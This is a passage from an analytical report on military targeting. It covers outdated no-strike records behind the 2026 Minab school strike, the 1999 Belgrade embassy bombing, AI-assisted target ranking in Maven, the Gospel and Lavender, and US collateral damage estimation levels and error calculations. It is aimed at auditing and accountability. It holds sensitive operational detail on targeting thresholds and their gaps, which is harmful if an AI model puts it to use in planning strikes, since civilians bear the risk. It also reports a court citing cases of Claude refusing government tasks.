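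The 2 percent rate is invented, and a single average can mislead. Suppose the records for 900 of the sites go wrong at 1 percent a year, and those for the other 100, on the edges of growing towns, at 11 percent. The average is still 2 percent, but after ten years about 155 records are wrong, and 69 of them are for those 100 sites. A unit with few analysts would do better to recheck the sites where civilians are moving in than to work through the list in order.

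The 2015 instruction requires neither. It allows reviews of an updated no-strike list to cover only the additions and deletions, on the grounds that staff have already verified the original entries. Under the instruction, images that support a CDE should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the commander grants a waiver and intelligence gives no sign of change. According to a footnote, however, this rule sets no standard for refreshing the database, so a target can have a new picture in its CDE and a ten-year-old description in its record.

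### Comparing old and new images

Automated change detection can find some of these outdated records. The software aligns two images of the same place so that matching pixels cover the same ground, and adjusts for differences in light and season. The simplest version subtracts one image from the other and marks every spot where the difference exceeds a threshold. Other programs use a neural network trained on pairs of images with labelled changes, such as a new wall or road, so that it learns to ignore shadows and parked cars. As with object detectors, the software flags harvested fields if the threshold is too low and misses narrow walls if it is too high.

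Software that compares old and new images of a target needs a recent image, a request to run it and someone to act on the alert. The request seems to be a weak point in US practice. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing former officials and others, that reviewers look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and normally send a target for comparison by computer vision if they notice an anomaly. But a reviewer who has not compared the old and new images has little reason to suspect an anomaly. Running the comparison on every planned target would avoid this problem but produce more alerts to read.

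Some platforms can also flag how recent their data is and prompt another check, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Users have to configure these functions, so an investigator would want to know how old the data had to be to trigger a warning and whether anyone had switched the warning off.

Comparing two images of a site can reveal only changes made between the dates they were taken. If a wall went up in 2015, comparing images from 2019 and 2026 will not show it as new. The older image therefore has to be the one from which an analyst first concluded that the site was military.

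### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. According to Just Security, an online legal journal, missile fragments were consistent with the Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. President Trump at one point blamed Iran without giving evidence. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible.

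The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Journalists and researchers later reconstructed its history from satellite images and other records:

- **2013.** The school building and the base are in one compound, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes.
- **2013 to 2016.** A barrier goes up between them. The New York Times (2026) found that watchtowers near the building had also gone. A Washington Post analysis, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried, dates the wall to 2015 and new separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.
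- **2017.** An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth.
- **2019.** A US analyst notices the changes and flags them in a digital intelligence tool that has no link to the target database, according to The Decoder.
- **2022 to 2024.** A wall also goes up around a nearby clinic, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

Newswav reported at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh directly on the school, while WBOI reported at least two direct hits on the school. Both accounts make a stray missile unlikely. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) concluded that the school may have been hit as part of a precision attack on the neighbouring complex. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it almost certainly hit the coordinates given.

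Sources give different death tolls. NPR reported some 165 dead in the first week. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. The New Arab cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175 in all. RUSI's figure is the highest, at "nearly 200". *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the general prosecutor in Minab announced a final figure of 156 in early April: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. The news outlet Drop Site, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescue workers, also found at least 156 dead. Bloomberg counts 123 children among more than 150 dead. The prosecutor's figure seems the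 best available, since it is itemised and an Iranian official had no obvious reason to understate the toll.

Reports on the cause appeared within two weeks. On 11 March the New York Times reported that the preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated target data. CNN's sources said that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information. The Decoder reported that analysts had reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and that the imagery was seven years old.

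If that age is right, the imagery dates from about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrances and the play area were already there. Old pictures alone therefore can't explain the error. To catch it, someone would also have had to look at the picture afresh and doubt the label. If the CDE analyst used those pictures, this broke the 90-day limit in the 2015 instruction, assuming the instruction still applied. The limit would not have covered pictures that only supported the database entry.

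It is also unclear whether other intelligence agencies vetted the target. Vetting is part of target development in the doctrine, and The Decoder describes it as optional.

#### What Congress has asked and the Pentagon has answered

In March, 46 Democratic senators and then more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon. The House letter of 12 March asked whether staff had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target. On 13 July, lawmakers again demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). On 8 October, more than 70 Democrats sent another letter about civilian casualties across the Iran war.

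The Pentagon opened a fuller investigation in March under a body outside Central Command. Egypt Independent reports that the findings reached Central Command in April. An official said the process had been delayed since then because investigators needed to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By October the report had been nearly complete for several months, but advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate draft has similar language.

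As of 22 November the Pentagon had still not stated the causes, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), an article on the Russian news site 72news.ru, which cites The Atlantic. Everything known about the investigation's findings therefore comes from leaks.

### Old records or too much speed

Some accounts blame Minab on human record-keeping. Albergotti's sources fault the people who gathered intelligence and compiled target lists over decades. They think software would probably have done better, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have exposed the mistake. RUSI also calls it human error, probably made worse by cuts to offices that work to reduce civilian harm. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on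 Iran* repeats their remark.

Other accounts emphasize the pace of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that although AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, it carried the error into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. Bloomberg's later reporting gives this argument some support, since investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the Minab strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, an Iranian account of the Bloomberg report, adds that staff lacked time to verify targets and that nobody from the civilian harm team examined the Minab site beforehand. Military Times cites a Politico report that Hegseth had cut Central Command's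 civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

Both readings may be right, because they explain different failures. The wall went up before Project Maven existed, so Maven can't have caused the original error. Analysts also missed the school in earlier reviews, when they were not under wartime pressure, so the record-keeping failure is the better established of the two. Speed could explain only why nobody caught the error in the last days. The public evidence for that is thin, because no source explains what "over-reliance on AI" meant in practice. Staff may have assumed that a target in Maven had already passed a check, or a language model's summary may have left out the site's history. These are guesses, and they would call for different remedies.

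The access logs for the target would help to settle the question, since they should show who opened the record in February, for how long, and with which images on the screen. If nobody opened it, the pace of the campaign becomes a much stronger explanation. If an analyst spent half an hour on it and still saw a naval building, more time would probably not have saved the school. The staff cuts are a separate cause, because a commander can assign more reviewers whatever the pace of the campaign or the quality of the database.

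Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence in itself violated the law-of-war requirement to take all feasible precautions. On that view, the military had a duty to check its intelligence however much software contributed to the error.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Very similar failures occurred in 1999, without AI. On the night of 7 May, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, about 300 metres away. Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, presented an official US account of the error in Beijing in June, and George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave a second to the House intelligence committee in July.

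Tenet described three failures. First, a CIA officer had the intended target's correct street address but not its exact position, and estimated it from the numbering on nearby streets, a method Tenet called wholly unsuitable for precision targeting. Second, the military and intelligence databases still placed the Chinese embassy at its old address across the river, although it had moved in 1996 and US officials had visited the new building. Third, none of the reviews caught either mistake. Pickering added that one intelligence officer had doubted the location and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

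The coordinates used in Belgrade were wrong for the intended target, whereas those used in Minab seem to have been right for a building with an outdated label. In both cases, staff found no conflict in the no-strike check because their records did not show the protected place where it stood. Each time, somebody inside the system had noticed a problem, but the warning did not reach anyone who acted on it. Belgrade shows that bad records can cause such a strike on their own, which supports the view that poor record-keeping explains Minab. It does not rule out that speed made matters worse in 2026.

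### Checks on a single record

A reviewer checking a target record can start by comparing the date of the newest image anyone examined with the date of the image used to label the site "military". If the dates are years apart, the reviewer should ask to see both images side by side, with the target's outline drawn on each. A new wall, a separate gate or a playground should stop the process until an analyst explains it. The record should also give the function of each building inside the outline, because a label such as "naval compound" does not describe the individual buildings.

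The reviewer should next check the date of the last human review, who did it and what that person looked at. A recent date is weak evidence by itself that the record is correct, as the repeated reviews at Minab show. Someone who confirmed the coordinates or checked that the code was valid may never have asked what the building was for. The reviewer should also ask whether analysts have left notes about the site in tools that do not feed the target database. At Minab such a note had existed for almost seven years.

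Finally, the reviewer can search open sources. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the Minab school had a website and had been online for years, and Albergotti notes that it also appeared in Iranian business listings. The search should start from the coordinates, since the name in a target record may be the old military one, and it should include maps and listings in the local language. Many village schools have no website, so an empty search is weak evidence that no school is there. If the search does find a school at the coordinates, that is reason enough to halt the strike until someone establishes who uses the building now.

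## Ranking targets and assembling strike proposals

Even with accurate records, staff usually have more possible targets than aircraft, missiles or hours, so they must decide which files to work on first and what to propose to the commander. For years they did this by copying information between separate programs. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

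### From detection to proposal

"Maven" refers to both a Pentagon programme, which includes the detectors, and the Maven Smart System, the platform where staff see the detectors' output. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The journalist Katrina Manson described the merged map to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", with white dots that have coordinates, an elevation and a friend-or-foe label.

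Public knowledge of the later steps comes mainly from Pentagon and Palantir demonstrations and from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. In the invented workshop case, these later steps would go roughly as follows.

When a detector draws a yellow box around a truck outside the workshop and a user selects the box, the platform opens a file for the truck. This starts a *nomination*, a proposal to treat something as a target. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that a Pentagon official said in an online demonstration that Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow. The click deserves more scrutiny than "magically" suggests, because it turns something an analyst noticed into something the staff may attack. The file should show who clicked and the reason they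 gave.

Staff then remove nominations that are not lawful targets and rank the rest by priority. For a chosen target, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other units that could strike it and ranks them. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, according to CSIS, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS's examples do not include civilian harm, although RUSI lists collateral damage estimation among Maven's tools. An overseer should therefore find out whether staff had the estimate when they compared the options or only after they had chosen one.

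The platform next sends the file up the chain of command for approval, then to the firing unit, and then back to analysts who examine the damage. It also restricts what each user sees according to role and security clearance, as Probasco explains. This protects secrets, but a commander or lawyer may approve a file without seeing everything the analyst saw, so a screenshot from the analyst's account is poor evidence of what the approver knew.

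Armed forces can automate some of these handovers. In *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan relays Palantir representatives' account from May 2026 that a person can approve a target and leave the software to connect the sensor to the weapon. In one of their examples, the software sends the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. These are a vendor's claims about what the product can do and do not show how US forces have set it up.

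Combining systems on one screen has advantages. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. An analyst's 2019 warning about the Minab school was stored in a tool with no link to the target database, and a platform that connected the two might have shown it to a reviewer. But analysts who used several unconnected systems could sometimes notice that two of them disagreed. A merged display can hide such a disagreement if the software picks one value and drops the other.

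### What language models add

Language models work mainly on text, such as intelligence reports, transcripts and lists of earlier detections. They generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so they can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, lists several tools that rely on such models. One lets users upload documents and ask questions about them, and another provides assistants that can search a command's own data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

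Officials have confirmed only part of this. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that Maven can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data but named none. He said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

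Ranking is less well established. The Arms Control Association writes, without naming a source, that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by type, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. The BBC's report, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites people familiar with the technology. They said that analysts fed Maven's data into Anthropic's Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. One source, who had seen a Palantir demonstration, said that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

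The one-page brief may matter more than the ranking, because a commander who reads only that page depends on the model's selection of facts. In the workshop case, the brief might accurately mention the night-time trucks and the crates but omit that only one informant reported the crates, or that the building was formerly a furniture workshop.

None of these officials mentioned software that drafts the legal justification for a strike. The closest task CSIS describes is *foreign disclosure*, deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies, where a model helps staff search the rules. Using a model to draft a legal opinion on a strike would raise a harder problem, because the lawyer is supposed to check the file independently. If a model wrote both the summary and the legal draft from the same data, any error in the data would affect both.

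### Which model is in use

Claude was the first advanced language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would supply the model. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, a day before the war on Iran began, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude, and the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

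US forces kept using Claude during the war. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection for its classified networks (Valinsky, 2026, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*). The announcement did not specify which of their products would run inside Maven.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports the clearest official statement on which models Maven uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all of the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago". He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. His remarks suggest that Maven now uses ChatGPT and Grok, but he gave no figures on how often each model makes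 factual errors.

The BBC's sources contradict part of his account. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as part of Maven. The Pentagon and these sources could both be right if the last users reached Claude through other systems, but nobody has said so publicly. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

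Courts have split over the supply chain risk label. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic could influence the model through training and updates, and cited times when Claude had supposedly refused government tasks. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposted his CNBC interview.

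An investigator of a strike in 2026 can't tell from the platform's name which model it was running. Claude probably wrote any summary that Maven produced in the first days of the war, and a different model may have written one for the same target in the summer. Different models, or different versions of one model, can summarize the same reports differently, so the record needs to include the model's name and version, the user's request and the documents the model received.

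### Claims about speed and staffing

Supporters of Maven cite many figures for its speed, and most measure different things. One comes from Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Economist's reporting on a classified US study.

| Claim | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, a think-tank researcher | Staff in one targeting cell, in army exercises |
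| Staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people | A retired colonel who led Maven's development at the 18th Airborne Corps, via Hvylya | Planning staff |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran | The US military | Targets struck |
| About 11,000 targets by day 32 | The Trump administration, via Democracy Now! | Targets struck |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | The White House, via the Arms Control Association | Targets struck |
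| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | An unnamed NGA official in Manson's book, via CSIS | Speed, with no stated test |
| Staff are "50 times more productive than the adversary" | Palantir's chief technology officer | Not stated |

The most famous comparison is between a targeting cell of 20 people and one of 2,000. The larger cell handled time-critical targeting in the 2003 Iraq invasion, where it had to find and hit fleeting targets. The smaller one worked in exercises that ended with live fire against practice targets. Most of the study's interviewees had built or used the system. Probasco also deliberately leaves out operational details, so readers cannot compare the two cells' tasks. The count of 20 excludes the people who made the software possible, including engineers from at least 21 companies. The gain may still be large,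 but the comparison does not show that an army could do the same work with one percent of the people.

The retired colonel's figure of one-tenth concerns a different job, planning a whole operation, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the exercise result.

Palantir's figure of a 50-fold gain is the weakest. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on Bloomberg television that 50 to 100 people needed six months to plan about a thousand targets for the 2003 war, while one person had now done the equivalent for twice as many targets in two weeks. Fifty people working for 26 weeks is 1,300 person-weeks per thousand targets, compared with one now. His example therefore implies a gain of at least 1,300 times, not 50, and he offered no evidence for either number.

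The strike counts are official figures, and outsiders have not checked most of them. Military planners had prepared many targets long before the war, so 1,000 strikes on the first day does not mean staff found and examined 1,000 targets that day. If the official totals are right, the average over the next 31 days was about 320 targets a day. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier figure. Manson told Democracy Now! that the total was "not exclusively down to AI", which seems right, since the total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were within reach.

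The counts also include mistakes. The Minab school was hit on the first day and presumably counts towards the thousand. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staffing. Supporting that conclusion would require comparing the share of wrong targets before and after Maven came into use, and no public source does this.

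Probasco reports that Army leaders want to go even faster and hope a firing unit will make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject targets. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The Gospel and Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software that proposes targets in large numbers. According to *Data, Decisions, and Death*, an essay from the Paris-based research network Arab Reform Initiative, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) identifies buildings where militants may be present, and Lavender identifies people whom it links to Hamas or other armed groups. Another tool tracks people through their phones. The essay reports that with such programs the military could produce as many targets in a month as it once did in a year.

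An analyst can check a claim about a building on a target list by looking at the building, at least to see whether families are going in and out. But membership of an armed group rarely shows in an image, so a program that scores people has to rely on indirect signs, such as who they are in contact with.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an article in +972 Magazine in April 2024. They described a program that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Early in the war, they said, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list, although it expected about one name in ten to be wrong. Officers reported spending around 20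 seconds on a name before approving a strike.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said in 2024 that it used no AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one, and that analysts had to examine each proposed target independently. Chatham House quotes a statement in which the military called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". Accounts sympathetic to the military describe a target room where lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise target suggestions, and where only a commander can order an attack.

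The two accounts conflict on whether Lavender predicts membership. They conflict less on review, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Logs of the analysts' decisions could settle much of the disagreement. If analysts examined the names independently, they should have rejected roughly one in ten, the share found to be wrong in the sample. A rejection rate near zero would mean that they were approving the list without independent review.

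The reported 10 percent error rate reflects Lavender's precision but not its recall. It also counts anyone with a "link to Hamas" as correctly identified, while the law of war sets a stricter test, since a person can have such links without being a fighter. The error rate alone cannot explain the death toll. The Arab Reform Initiative essay argues that the software amplified existing practices, and also points to Israeli commanders' willingness to accept more civilian casualties per strike.

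### How a ranking can mislead

A target's score depends on several choices made by people, including how to combine different considerations, even though it looks like a measurement. In this invented example, which may differ from how real platforms work, staff score three possible targets from 0 to 10 on how much their loss would hurt the enemy, how strong the evidence is, and how urgent a strike would be. The software multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results for each target.

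| Possible target | Importance | Evidence | Urgency | Total if importance counts most (50/20/30) | Total if evidence counts most (30/50/20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop (suspected weapons store) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Fuel depot | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Radio mast | 6 | 9 | 3 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

The workshop ranks first under one set of weights and last under the other, even though the evidence is the same. The first set puts it at the top despite weak evidence because the building would be important *if* it held rockets. A commander who sees only the order cannot tell that the top entry has the weakest evidence. Anyone checking a ranked list should ask for the separate scores, the weights, and the name of the person who set the weights.

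The choices are harder to find in a program that learns from data, because some of them lie in the training examples. One of Abraham's sources said the team that trained Lavender had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A program trained on such examples gives high scores to other people whose phone records look like a civil defence worker's. It would also do well in a test that used the same loose labels, so a reviewer needs to see how the trainers defined membership as well as the test result.

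Lowering the cut-off score for a target list can raise its error rate. In a hypothetical example, the 1,000 people with the highest scores go on a list, and a check finds that 10 percent of them were wrongly identified. Commanders then ask for more targets, so staff lower the cut-off and add the next 1,000 names. These people resemble known members less closely, and 40 percent of them are wrongly identified. The full list now has 500 wrong names out of 2,000, or 25 percent, so staff who still quote 10 percent understate the error rate. Each time staff lower the cut-off, they need to check a new sample of the added names.

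Ranking can also favour the places that sensors observe most. If drones circle one district every day and another once a week, the first will produce more detections and fuller files, and its buildings may rank higher even if the second district holds more rockets. Further surveillance then goes to the places at the top of the list, which widens the gap in coverage.

Written reports can share an error, as the image and radio sources beside the barracks did, because several entries may come from a single report. Suppose one in ten buildings like the workshop is a weapons store, and a real store is four times as likely as an ordinary building to produce a report of crates (again, invented figures). One report raises the probability from 10 to about 31 percent, and three independent reports raise it to about 88 percent. But if the second report repeats the first informant's story and the third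 summarizes the other two, the probability is still about 31 percent, though the platform may show three entries in either case.

In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a critic of these systems, describes how errors pass along such a chain. She cites an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic conversations. In one case, she says, a model mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list, though someone caught the mistake.

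If nobody had caught the mistake, the wrong word could have appeared in the translation, in a summary of it, and in the reasons for a person's place on the list. A reviewer comparing these documents would have found that they agreed. To find the mistake, someone who understands Arabic would have had to listen to the recording.

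## Estimating which buildings and people a strike could reach

After staff rank the proposed strikes, someone still has to work out what the top one could do to nearby people and buildings. US analysts do this with collateral damage estimation (CDE), which has up to five levels. At levels 1 to 4, they check whether any civilians or civilian buildings are close enough to the target for the risk to exceed a set threshold. They go on to level 5, a casualty estimate, if the first four levels can't rule this out or if that type of target always requires one.

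The fullest public account of the US method for collateral damage estimation (CDE) is still the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction, CJCSI 3160.01B. Developers have since updated the US CDE software to edition E, according to *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a fiscal year 2025 report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. The 2015 instruction, the 2009 US edition and French doctrine all have five levels, so the current US method probably does too.

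### The same test at four levels

The *collateral effects radius* is the distance from a detonation within which the risk to civilians or buildings exceeds the threshold. Analysts look it up in a table and draw it on the map from the edge of the target or from the aimpoint (the spot the weapon should hit). The area this covers is the *collateral hazard area*.

If nothing civilian lies inside the area, the analyst records the estimate as "low" and stops. If something does, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level. The radius there is usually smaller because the analyst has ruled out some weapons or restricted how the crew may use the one that remains. A "low" at level 3 or 4 therefore holds only if the crew follows those restrictions.

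The process might run as follows for the workshop. The radii are invented, and the distances are measured from the workshop wall.

| Level | What the crew may use | Radius | Civilian objects inside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | 900 m | The three houses, the clinic and part of the town | High |
| 2 | Guided weapons only | 250 m | The three houses and the clinic | High |
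| 3 | One chosen weapon | 140 m | The three houses | High |
| 4 | That weapon, with further restrictions to contain its effects | 50 m | The house at 30 m | High |

One house is still inside the area after level 4, so the case goes to level 5. If the nearest house were 60 metres away, the analyst would record "CDE 4 low" and nobody would have to estimate casualties.

The estimate can depend on whether analysts measure from the target's outline or from the aimpoint. If the workshop is 16 metres across, an aimpoint in the middle is 38 metres from the first house, which is inside the 50-metre area. If the workshop were 50 metres across and the house stood the same distance from its wall, the house would be 55 metres from the aimpoint and the estimate would be low. The Joint Chiefs allow both starting points, and at level 2 they tell analysts to try the aimpoint when measuring from the outline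 doesn't give a low estimate. This is reasonable as long as the crew uses that aimpoint, so a reviewer should compare it with the coordinates the crew received.

### The search at level 1

The Joint Chiefs call level 1 the most important and complex step. At this level, the analyst confirms that someone has positively identified the target, marks its outline on an image, and checks that the rules of engagement allow the strike. The analyst also checks whether the building has a civilian use. If a carpenter still rented the front room of the workshop, the strike would need a level 5 estimate however far away the neighbours lived.

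The analyst then draws the widest hazard area and lists what is in it. The list has to include houses, the clinic, tents, cemeteries, civilian power lines, any human shields and any site that could release something dangerous, such as a fertiliser store. Analysts may leave out a building only if it is clearly uninhabitable. The Joint Chiefs give animal pens and buildings without roofs as examples, but leaving out roofless buildings is risky in a bombed town, where a family may be living in one under a tarpaulin.

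With a radius of 900 metres, the area covers about 2.5 square kilometres. The no-strike list may include only some of the buildings there, so the analyst has to search an image for the others. A building missed at this point is also left out at levels 3 and 4, where the analyst measures the distance to the nearest civilian object identified at level 1. Suppose the analyst mistook the house at 30 metres for an animal shed. The nearest object would then be the house at 55 metres, and the strike would pass level 4 as "low" even though a family lives 30 metres from the wall.

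A reviewer can look for this mistake without any weapon data by marking every building near the target on a recent image and comparing the marks with the analyst's list. If the analyst's own image is more than 90 days old, the Joint Chiefs allow the process to continue but require the analyst to present the additional risk to the commander. The reviewer should ask whether that happened.

### What a low estimate means

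At levels 1 to 3, the Joint Chiefs set the radius so that an unprotected person standing beyond it on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform has less than a 10 percent probability of a serious wound. They set no separate threshold for children.

People can therefore still be hurt when the estimate is "low". If 20 people stood just outside the area, each with a risk just under 10 percent, almost two of them would on average suffer serious wounds, and the estimate would still be low. The real risk at the edge is probably smaller, because the radius includes an allowance for error and the tables round the radius up. Even so, the Joint Chiefs exclude live-fire training from the method because it allows more risk than is acceptable in training.

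At level 4, the threshold is less than 1 percent structural damage to buildings from blast. The analyst can switch from people to buildings because the restrictions at this level keep most fragments inside the target or the ground. The Joint Chiefs also assume that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing building.

Both assumptions have gaps. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs wrote that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown out by blast, although operations had shown it to be a significant hazard, so the level 4 radius did not account for it. Since then, a US test program has detonated munitions in the ground and beneath structures to measure debris, among other effects. DOT&E reports that the program's data were used in fiscal year 2025 to improve the methods behind the CDE software, but not whether the level 4 radii grew as a result.

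The assumption that civilians are indoors is wrong wherever they gather outside. If a market were 90 metres from the workshop, inside the level 3 area, the case would go to level 5 regardless of the level 4 result for the houses.

The 2015 instruction also states the level 4 threshold in two ways. One passage limits the *amount* of structural damage to less than 1 percent, and others limit the *probability* of damage to less than 1 percent. A house certain to lose half a percent of its structure would meet the first limit and fail the second. Anyone auditing a level 4 estimate needs to know which limit the tables use.

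Level 4 also requires the analyst to judge what the neighbouring buildings are made of, since a weak house fails at a greater distance than a strong one. Suppose the house at 30 metres is reinforced concrete and the house at 55 metres is mud brick, with invented radii of 25 and 65 metres. An analyst who checks only the nearest house records "low", and one who checks the weakest records "high". The Joint Chiefs allow either approach, or a separate check of each building, if the analyst is consistent and notes the choice. If the analyst can't tell what a building is made of, the table supplies an average value, which is too small for a house weaker than average.

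### Adding delivery error to location error

Each radius has two parts, the distance the weapon's effects reach at that level's threshold and the total error, which allows for the weapon landing away from the target's true position. The total error combines the delivery error (the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90 percent of weapons should land) with the target location error at 90 percent.

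The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, known as the root sum of squares. With a delivery error of 3 metres and a location error of 4 metres, the total is √(9 + 16) = 5 metres. Adding the errors directly would give 7 metres, which is too much because two independent errors are seldom both large in the same direction.

The larger error has the most effect on the total. Halving the delivery error from 3 to 1.5 metres reduces the total from 5 to only about 4.3 metres, while halving the location error from 4 to 2 metres reduces it to about 3.6. A more accurate weapon therefore helps little if the staff know only roughly where the target is.

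In the workshop case, suppose the level 4 radius of 50 metres consists of 45 metres of weapon effects and 5 metres of total error. If the coordinates came from a poor source and had a location error of 12 metres, the total error would be about 12.4 metres and the radius about 57 metres, so the area would also include the house at 55 metres. The analyst might not notice, because each published radius is a single number that already includes a standard allowance for error. A reviewer should therefore compare the accuracy stated in the target record with the accuracy that the table assumes.

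This calculation covers ordinary scatter but not blunders. No realistic allowance for location error would have covered the 300 metres between the intended target in Belgrade and the Chinese embassy.

### What the software does

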